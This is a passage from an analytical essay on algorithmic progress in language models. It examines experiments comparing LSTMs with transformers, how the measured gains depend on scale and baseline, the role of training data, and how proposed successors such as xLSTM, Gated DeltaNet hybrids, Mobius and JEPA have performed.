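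A member of the original team called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. In the same post, the writer still estimates progress at several-fold a year, because multiple methods, though flawed, all suggest that rate.

### Training both architectures side by side

An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers choose each model's methods and compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers from scratch on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and test. Their LSTM has one layer and follows a strong recipe from 2017. Their "modern" transformer has the refinements that were standard by 2023. For a "retro" transformer, they reversed four of these: the function inside the feed-forward network, the normalization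 that keeps the numbers in a stable range, the encoding of position, and the schedule for shrinking the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).

The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each architecture, the team tested eight learning rates at each of 11 widths. It trained every model in the scaling runs on 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

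With the loss floor set at 1.9, the fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to a transformer made the curve noticeably steeper, while later refinements to the transformer barely changed the slope. In a separate run, replacing the standard optimizer with an older one also had little effect on the slope.

To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOPs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and the fitted curves give a ratio of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. On those curves, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

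The figure for 2017 roughly agrees with evidence from that year. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the training compute reported in the original transformer paper, where the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs and a rival translation system of similar quality took 7.7 × 10^19. Ho and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of 61-fold, also for translation. This agreement is only mild support because the rivals and the task were different, but it suggests that the first few steps of the extrapolation are about right.

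Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 budget. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold, so an LSTM would have needed more than 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the transformer. Because the separate gains multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Step | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
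|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute | 352 | 72% |
| From that split to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other refinements tested | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The value in the middle row comes from Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data, not from architecture, and it rises with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from published formulas rather than by training models.

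Gundlach and colleagues also tested the refinements one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing before each operation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, and the newer way of encoding position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains for the four changes in the retro transformer predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but making all four at once gave only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Multiplying separately measured improvements will therefore overstate total progress.

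### Exponential progress against one baseline, none against another

When an architecture's gain depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. In the invented example, suppose a developer adopts the architecture with m = 2 and b = 0.15 at a budget of 1,000 units, then raises the budget tenfold every year and invents nothing more. Measured at the new architecture's budget, its gain over the old one is 32 in the first year, 100 in the second and 316 in the third, so progress looks exponential, at more than threefold a year. If the new architecture is the baseline instead, the gain is 1 every year, meaning no improvement, because the method hasn't changed.

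Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with real designs. They take a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with growing budgets and calculate the gain in each year. The gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over transformers without experts stays at about 2x.

The zero depends on their assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains at large compute budgets, and both found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, mixture-of-experts models also steepened the curve while remaining transformers, so the slope can change without a new architecture replacing the transformer. The point about baselines holds either way.

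This dependence on scale also affects how to interpret the 22,000-fold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical world that switches to transformers in 2018 and changes nothing else until 2025, while the transformer's advantage grows tenfold through scaling alone. A method like Ho and colleagues' would count that growth as an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody improved an algorithm during those seven years. Forethought tried to remove this effect using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. It calculated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs. Nearly all of that smaller gain still comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

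### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The total of 3,360 is the least reliable number in the study. It comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's newsletter describes the first version's extrapolation, across five orders of magnitude, as heroic. Over that distance, a small error in the slope greatly changes the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% (only 0.0065) in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also changed when they revised the study, and their abstract in the program of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,930.

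The gain also depends on the choice of endpoint. Chinchilla already used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs in 2022, about 45 times the budget the calculation uses for 2023. At Chinchilla's budget, the same curves give a gain of roughly 15,000.

The total's closeness to 22,000 also shouldn't carry much weight. Gundlach and colleagues present the remaining gap as a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested refinements could explain. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated theirs from 2014. Halving every eight months over the full 11 years would give about 90,000.

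The estimated share of progress due to the switch is less sensitive to the 25% changes than the estimated total. Across those changes, the switch to transformers and the better split of compute together still accounted for more than half of the gain, measured on a log scale.

A more serious worry is that the comparison was unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tried a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse than the one-layer version at every size. They also tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting in the older recipe, but it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They concede that the right settings might still narrow the gap or even change the slope. Their LSTM also learned from corrections that reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128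 tokens of each training text. But 128 tokens is very short, and longer texts would probably have favored the transformer.

The best evidence on this comes from Apple, where Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained an adapted LSTM with about 7 billion parameters and compared it with a transformer of the same size in *ParaRNN*. The LSTM reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 9.16, and the transformer reached 9.55. Benchmark results were mixed, with the LSTM doing better on school science questions and the transformer doing better at working out what a pronoun refers to. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that an LSTM at this scale should have needed over a thousand times as much compute to match the transformer.

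The two results are compatible because the two LSTMs are very different. Danieli and colleagues started from a modern transformer and replaced its attention with LSTM cells. They kept the many layers and the feed-forward networks, added two components from the state-space model Mamba, and simplified the cells so that each number in the memory updates without depending on the others. Much of the 352-fold gain may therefore come from the other parts of a transformer rather than from attention. This experiment supports Gwern's guess that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense, better than the 2017 LSTM's curve does. Newer rivals of the transformer give a more direct test because their designers built them for large scale from the start.

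### Data or algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiment couldn't detect any gain from better data. They took their estimate of that gain, a factor of about 3, from other studies.

An experiment from September 2026 directly measured the effect of better training data. It combined openly published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public datasets from the same years. The datasets ranged from a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users to a far larger one filtered for usefulness by a trained classifier. The combinations were trained on budgets of up to 10^19 FLOPs and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7.

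This is compatible with the finding that architecture accounts for most of the progress, because the two experiments cover different periods and use different measures. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that begins in 2019 leaves out the switch to transformers, which makes up 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Choosing more instructive training text also improves scores on benchmark questions but not loss on a fixed body of text. Both experiments cover later refinements to the transformer, and their estimates of those gains roughly agree, at 2.6 and 3.7.

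The factor of 12.0 also needs some caution, because the two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44, but changing data and recipe at once improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate refinements in Gundlach and colleagues' tests overlapped in much the same way. Data selection may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but did harm when compute was plentiful.

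Other evidence also suggests that architecture has contributed little to progress since the transformer appeared. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years later. The author's best guess is that overall efficiency, including gains from training after pretraining, improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. The two designs differ far too little to explain that gain. The author attributes most of it to data, including text written by other models, and thinks growing gains from a few older inventions probably account for part of it, but finds that neither explanation fully accounts for the estimated gain.

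*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports a similar view by comparing training costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat matched it seven years later for $73. The essay roughly divides that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. It describes these factors as guesses, but they suggest that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is too high in his estimate that algorithmic progress runs at about fourfold a year. According to the essay, his figure may count some hardware improvements twice.

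If better data caused most of the improvement after 2019, that improvement supports neither side of the dispute about architecture, because better data is neither a new architecture nor simply more compute for the old one.

### Why the gain took years to arrive

Compute-equivalent gain is measured in arithmetic operations, not hours, so it misses what may have been the transformer's greatest practical advantage, parallel training. A graphics chip is fast because it does thousands of operations at once. Training a recurrent network token by token leaves much of the chip idle, and adding chips doesn't shorten the chain of steps. Two training runs with the same number of FLOPs could therefore take very different amounts of time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may understate the transformer's contribution for this reason, since the design let developers use far more compute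 than before.

Danieli and colleagues had to remove this obstacle before they could train their LSTM. Their method treats the memory's contents at every token as the unknowns in one system of equations. It guesses all of them at once, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around the guess, and solves the linear system by combining steps in pairs, the same trick that shortens a long list of swaps. It then repeats the process with the improved guess. Three rounds were enough for their networks, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a token-by-token calculation. The method reached this scale eight years after the transformer, when the field had already built its software and chips around attention.

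The transformer suited the hardware, but developers still had to buy it. According to Ho and colleagues, training budgets doubled about every six months. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling exponents imply that this growth alone raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by roughly 70% a year. Until 2022, developers missed part of the benefit because they split their budgets wrongly between parameters and data. The mistake was expensive to find because it mattered little in small runs.

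Much of the transformer's advantage also didn't show up in small runs. A researcher who compared the two architectures at 10^15 FLOPs would have seen a useful gain of about eightfold, but no sign that it would reach the thousands at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms, and that some methods that look worse in small tests may be better at scale.

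### Whether this was a jump

The transformer was clearly a jump in design. Loss curves can't show whether it also brought a new kind of ability. The best candidate for one, GPT-3's learning from examples in its prompt, came three years later, after a great deal of scaling.

Whether the transformer brought a sudden jump in performance depends on the trend it is compared with. A 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals about four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, while their own estimate of 7.2-fold equals less than two. But if much of their trend came from the transformer's own growing advantage, ordinary progress was slower than they thought and the jump was larger by comparison. The other refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested add up to only a 2.6-fold gain, far below 77. Still, users in 2017 could see only a small improvement, a couple of points on a translation score. The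 transformer changed the rate of improvement more than the immediate level of performance, and its advantage grew over the following years.

Gundlach and colleagues see a pattern of long refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and they suggest that future progress may depend on finding another. A single case is weak evidence for this. An architecture with a steeper curve could also bring a sudden improvement. The transformer's advantage grew slowly because the compute to exploit it didn't exist yet. Forethought considers a scenario in which nobody discovered the transformer until 2026, and estimates that even a badly built one would then have beaten the LSTM by a factor of 100. If the next architecture has a steeper curve, its developers could test it from the start with the huge amounts of compute that transformers have made normal, and an advantage that took the transformer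 years to show could appear within a few training runs.

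## How proposed successors to the transformer have performed

Researchers have proposed many successors to the transformer since 2017. In the best controlled tests, the successful ones need roughly 1.5 to 2 times less data or compute than a transformer, and none has shown a reliably steeper scaling curve. Others have succeeded only on a narrow task, or researchers have not yet compared them with a transformer trained with the same resources.

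### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than a hundred models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, across ten designs. Every model trained on the same web text for the same number of steps. The table gives the loss after pretraining for five of the designs.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
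|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.58 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size but clearly behind at the largest, even though it used more computation there. The mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output distributions into one, had the lowest loss at every size, but its largest model took 75% more computation than the largest plain transformer. Going from base to large cut loss by only 3% for the Performer, an early design whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, against 8% for the plain transformer. Of the ten designs,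 the plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size.

Loss was also an imperfect guide to ability. The XL Funnel Transformer and the large plain transformer both reached a loss of 1.61. After further training on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the Funnel Transformer scored 79.8 and the plain one 86.4.

Tay and colleagues gave every design nearly the same training recipe, which may have suited some better than others. They also tested only the designs of the time. Later designs with attention that needs less compute have largely avoided the Performer's trouble with scale, which had seemed to be a general problem with such attention.

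### A memory of fixed size

Attention keeps a key and a value for every token it has read. Linear attention, the idea behind the Performer, drops the softmax, and the weighted sum of values for a query q then becomes

(k₁·q)v₁ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ = Sq, where S = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

The right-hand side needs only the matrix S. The network can add the product of each new token's key and value to S and then discard both, so its memory stays the same size however long the text gets. State-space models such as Mamba use a similar update, derived differently.

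A plain sum never forgets, so old associations pile up in S and interfere with each other. Gated DeltaNet, a component of several recent models, corrects the memory before writing to it. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this version:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. When α = 1 and β = ½, the bracket erases whatever S held under the key k, and the last term stores v in its place. A later query equal to k returns v.

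The factor of 2 lets the update swap columns of the memory S rather than only erase, so the memory can track the balls and boxes that give transformers trouble. Suppose v is zero and k has 1/√2 in position 1, −1/√2 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere. As α and β approach 1, the bracket approaches the matrix that exchanges columns 1 and 3 of S and leaves the others unchanged. This carries out the instruction "swap 1 and 3", and one layer can keep applying such swaps until the list ends.

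All these designs are weak at recall, because a matrix of fixed size can't hold an arbitrarily long list. Attention can look up any earlier token.

The most thorough test of a model without attention comes from the makers of xLSTM, a modernized LSTM that stores its memory in a matrix. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute across the whole range.

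When xLSTM and the transformer were each trained at their best size for the compute budget, loss depended on the number of parameters in almost the same way for both. This suggests that xLSTM did better because its memory updates need less compute, which left more for a larger network. This saving grows as training texts get longer, since attention then takes up more of the transformer's compute. But it doesn't mean that xLSTM learns more per parameter.

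Beck and colleagues also report that xLSTM's scaling exponent stays constant when a model trains on far more tokens per parameter than is optimal. Transformers have the same property, so this shows that xLSTM scales dependably, but not that its curve is steeper than a transformer's. They also compared xLSTM with a fairly old design, a dense transformer of the type Meta released as Llama 2 in 2023.

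Linear attention has scaled in image models too. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that as vision transformers with modified linear attention grew larger, their loss fell along a power law similar to that of standard attention.

### Hybrids

Most developers who adopt these recurrent memories also keep some attention layers. Their hybrid models alternate the two kinds of layer, using recurrent layers to track changes and attention layers to look things up.

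Merrill and colleagues prove that, under standard conjectures, neither a transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet can solve certain problems at every length, but a hybrid of the two can. One such problem is running a program that shuffles a set of pointers many times and then uses one of them to find an entry in a long table. In their small-scale tests, both pure designs got worse as the problem grew, while the hybrid stayed essentially perfect. When they removed the factor of 2, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% on programs with 128 updates.

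The team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, to compare with its own transformer, Olmo 3. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in the rest. The team trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens, about as much text as Olmo 3, with nearly the same settings.

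Olmo Hybrid matched its predecessor's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its predecessor's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. By those measures, it was about 1.5 and 2 times as token-efficient. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code. A second stage on selected data gave it a small lead on most coding tests. On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, the team reports an improvement of 14.1 points, but only 6 of those points remain when both models use the same method of adapting to long texts.

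One pair of models is not enough to estimate a scaling exponent, so the team also trained three architectures at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss at five amounts of training data. All three architectures used the same data and optimizer. The fitted law has separate exponents for parameters (p) and data (d). If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, loss falls with compute with an exponent of pd/(p + d), shown in the last column.

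| Architecture | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Implied exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The differences are within the statistical noise, and if anything they favor the transformer. The coefficient for data, the equivalent of k in the simpler formula, did differ reliably. With all the exponents fixed at 0.22, it was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The ratio of the two, raised to the power 1/0.22, is 1.77, so the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to shrink that part of the error to the same level.

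Merrill and colleagues expected this pattern. They treat language modeling as a huge collection of separate small tasks, some common and some rare. A more expressive architecture can learn a larger share of them, which makes each token of text more useful, but it doesn't change the rate at which rarer tasks appear in the data. The constant therefore improves while the exponent stays the same. The team projects that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection extrapolates from uncertain fits, and at 10^22 FLOPs the 95% interval for the projected difference in loss includes zero.

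Hybrids are now nearly as large as the largest open model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to LMSYS (2026), an organization that develops software for running models, 69 of its layers use linear attention and 24 use full attention, close to the same three-to-one ratio. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. This figure includes the effects of all the changes from K2, among them a new way of passing information between layers, sparser experts and better training data, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from linear attention. The company also concedes that K3 trailed the best proprietary models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

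K2 had come out a year earlier. If Ho and colleagues are right that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, a year of ordinary progress reduces it by a factor of 2.8, which would put the largest hybrid roughly on trend.

Greater expressive power may also have little to do with why companies build hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear both use delta-rule layers without the factor of 2, so they lack the feature that mattered most in the tests with pointers, but these layers still save memory. At 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer of Olmo 3's size stores 128 to 512 megabytes per text, depending on the variant, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte.

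### Models that learn as they read

The DeltaNet update can also be understood as a form of training. If the memory returns Sk when it should return v, one step of gradient descent on the squared error adds a multiple of (v − Sk)kᵀ to S. Multiplying this out gives the same two operations as before, erasing the old value and writing the new one. So a hybrid takes a step of gradient descent at every token, but the step changes only S, its memory of the text it is reading, and not the model's parameters.

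Titans, a design from researchers at Google, extends this idea by replacing the matrix with a small neural network and adjusting its weights by gradient descent while the model reads. Tokens that the memory predicts badly cause larger changes, and older content gradually fades. The same group's later work on nested learning treats a model as components that learn at different speeds, some changing at every token and others only rarely. In the group's published language tests, which used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, the new designs had somewhat lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. However, comparisons at a few small sizes cannot show whether the new designs have a steeper scaling curve.

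Core Automation has a similar aim. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to supply the last missing piece of general AI. He now thinks that models keep getting better at tasks their developers define in advance but still fail to adapt to new ones after release.

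Tworek considers both existing ways to adapt a released model inadequate. A model can learn something new from text in its prompt, but it loses this when the chat ends or the software compresses the conversation history. Fine-tuning permanently changes the parameters, but it takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in learning procedure that selects which experiences to keep and how to connect them to existing knowledge. Anil regards chain of thought as a patch for the limited depth of networks, which can do only a few dozen to about a hundred layers of computation before they must produce a token.

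These are reasonable descriptions of real weaknesses, and the point about depth agrees with the proofs. But they are also statements of intent, and Core Automation has not yet shown a design that can be compared with a transformer.

### Small recurrent reasoners

Some designers have tried to get more reasoning out of very small networks by running them many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 has 27 million parameters, divided between a module that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The Tiny Recursive Model, from later that year, simplifies the idea to one network with 7 million parameters.

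1. The network starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and a hidden vector for its working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the whole cycle, and training rewards each revision that brings the answer closer to the solution.

Both did well on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 45% of the puzzles, more than many language models thousands of times its size.

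The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score fell by only about five percentage points. Most of the success therefore came from repeatedly refining the answer and from the training procedure, both of which work with a transformer. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that these solvers train on the example grids of the evaluation puzzles and assign an identity to each puzzle, so they can't pick up a new rule just from seeing its examples.

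BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway, can work on the evaluation puzzles without training on their examples. As it reads a puzzle's examples, it updates a recurrent memory, much as linear attention does, while its parameters stay fixed. It then works on the test grid by repeatedly transforming a hidden workspace, reading from the memory each time, and decodes only the final answer.

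BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts per puzzle. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one graphics chip, at a calculated cost of $0.0007. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low setting and cost $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. A price cut for Luna later reduced that ratio to about 11.

The comparison is limited because Pathway calculated its own cost from the rental price of hardware, while the figure for OpenAI's Luna is a retail price. Luna is also a general model, whereas BDH-CQ trained on a large collection of grid puzzles. Testing whether BDH-CQ's architecture helps would require training a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles with the same compute. Outsiders can't easily do this because Pathway keeps the dimensions, update rules and full training recipe secret. Auditors without access to the weights reproduced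 the score, but they are also co-authors of the paper.

Engdahl and colleagues' own stress tests are more informative than the headline result. They showed the model examples of a rule at a small scale and then tested it at larger ones. The model extended lines to the edge of the grid correctly in all 48 cases, even when the distance was more than twice that in the examples. It was worse at sorting bars by height. After examples with two to four bars, it sorted five almost perfectly, but it succeeded in only 8 of 24 cases with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. On another set of eight-bar tests, adding an example with eight bars raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the model had partly failed to extend the rule and partly lacked the capacity to carry it out.

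Pathway has measured only low-cost performance on one kind of puzzle, by a model that does not change its parameters after training. Its public statements go well beyond this. In an interview for *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, called transformers naturally ill-suited to learning from experience and described continual learning as one of the company's original goals. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* repeated the claim that a "post-transformer" era has begun.

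### One store of knowledge for every layer

Mobius, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, keeps the transformer's attention but joins its feed-forward networks into one large memory that every layer can search. Researchers commonly think a transformer stores knowledge in these networks. Each layer of a transformer has its own, so information stored in layer 40 cannot help layer 10 until the model has generated a token and starts again from the first layer. In Mobius, an early layer can retrieve information that a transformer would store near the top, and a late layer can retrieve information that was missed earlier. In larger versions, a router activates only a few blocks of this memory at a time, as in a mixture-of-experts model.

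The much better of the two experiments in *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) compared a Mobius model with a transformer, both trained from scratch. Each had 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active per token. Mobius was ahead throughout training and reached the transformer's final MMLU score with 62.6% of the data, a 1.6-fold gain in data efficiency. The result is promising, but it covers only one model size and one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether Mobius changes the scaling exponent.

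In the other experiment, the team converted an existing model, Qwen3.5-35B, to the new design, trained it on another trillion tokens, and then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The converted model answered requests nearly four times as fast as the original and scored slightly higher on average across nine general benchmarks, at 67.9 against 65.1. The extra training could explain the higher scores. It may also explain much of the speedup, which came mainly from shorter chains of thought. On one algebra question, Mobius used 516 tokens while Qwen used 2,364, about half of them to repeat and check its work. Developers can train an ordinary transformer to be less wordy too. Qwen3.5 is also itself a hybrid, so the experiment didn't compare Mobius with a pure transformer.

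机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* ("With the transformer at its ceiling, can Mobius start a revolution in next-generation model architecture?", 2026) compares Mobius to the step from recurrent networks to transformers. Mobius connects every layer to all the stored knowledge, much as attention connected every token directly to every earlier one. The analogy describes the design well, but the transformer mattered because its advantage grew over several orders of magnitude of compute, and nobody has tested whether Mobius has an advantage that grows in the same way.

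### Writing in parallel

Text diffusion models work on a whole stretch of text at once instead of writing from left to right. In the common version, the network is trained to fill in tokens that have been hidden at random. To write, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats with the remaining blanks. Because each pass can fill in many tokens, this can be much faster than writing one token at a time. The network can also use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

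In 2024, Shen Nie and colleagues fitted an early scaling law for diffusion language models. Loss fell with compute at about the same rate as for ordinary language models, so the exponent was again similar. The constant was worse, though, and the diffusion models needed around 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The same group later trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and its benchmark scores were close to those of ordinary models of that size.

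Text diffusion models usually fill in the blanks with a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions. They therefore change the task and the order of writing more than the architecture. Their success would be hard to cite as proof that the transformer has reached its limits.

### Predicting abstract states

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed the most ambitious of these alternatives, because his would also replace text as the main source of learning. He argues that scaling LLMs will never lead to human-level AI. A system that predicts every pixel of a video must guess how every leaf on a tree will move, even though most of that movement is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts a summary of the video.

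During training, one encoder turns the visible part of a video into vectors and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second set of vectors from the first. The encoders can leave out unpredictable details because the system never has to reconstruct the picture. Training fails if both encoders produce the same vector for every video, since every prediction is then perfect but the system has learned nothing. A common remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first, so that training cannot directly adjust the target to make it easier to predict.

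Such a system can plan from a picture of the goal. It predicts the summary that each possible action would lead to and chooses the action that would bring it closest to the goal. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, which has about a billion parameters, moved objects it had never seen before, according to the publication Transformer in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

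This is a real result on a narrow task, but it doesn't compare V-JEPA 2 with language models at equal compute. It is unclear what a fair test would be, because error in predicting summaries can't be compared with loss on text. V-JEPA 2's encoders are also transformers. LeCun objects to what LLMs learn from and what they predict, and his design could succeed without a new way of moving information through a network.

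The evidence is mixed on whether text prediction produces an internal model of the world. Transformer describes two experiments. A small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board and used it to play. A network trained on driving directions in New York predicted turns almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible routes. Products based on world models are at an early stage. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds them, called the general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents." LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars without plans for revenue.

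Another new entrant, Accelerated Understanding, does not use language at all. Founded by Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, it uses neural operators to predict physical processes. A neural operator learns to turn one function into another, rather than one list of numbers into another as a typical network does. For example, it can learn to turn the temperature everywhere in a material now into the temperature everywhere a second later. It can also work with grids of different fineness.

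凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, repeats the company's claim that its model accepts 5 trillion units of data in one prompt, some 5 million times as many as leading language models. The number is less impressive than it sounds. If a unit is one point in a simulation, a cube with 17,000 points along each edge already contains about 5 trillion, and neighboring points usually have nearly the same values. Anandkumar's earlier research matched conventional weather forecasting in accuracy. But this architecture is for a different job, and success at it would be little evidence of whether transformers will keep improving at reasoning or writing.

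### Why a better design is hard to recognize

Small tests take little compute, but a design that does well in them can fall behind at larger scales, as Tay and colleagues found. Researchers may also reject a design that performs poorly in small tests but would improve quickly with scale.

Measuring the curve itself takes a lot of compute. The training runs that Beck and colleagues collected used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs in total, more than half of what Chinchilla's training took, to compare just two architectures. Smaller studies use less compute, but their results are noisy. In the study behind Olmo Hybrid, the transformer's fitted exponent for parameters was 38% higher than the pure Gated DeltaNet's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the transformer's exponent for compute was 33% higher than the LSTM's. These are different exponents,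 so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a study the size of Olmo Hybrid's could miss an advance as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer.

Years of tuning also favor the transformer, since new architectures usually inherit settings chosen for it. Merrill and colleagues kept most of Olmo 3's choices to make the comparison clean, so the hybrid may have done worse than it could have. Other comparisons are biased toward the new architecture, because its inventors know how to get the best from it and may compare it with a standard transformer that is several years old. Inventors are also more likely to publish when their design wins. The favorable results for xLSTM and Mobius both come from their inventors.

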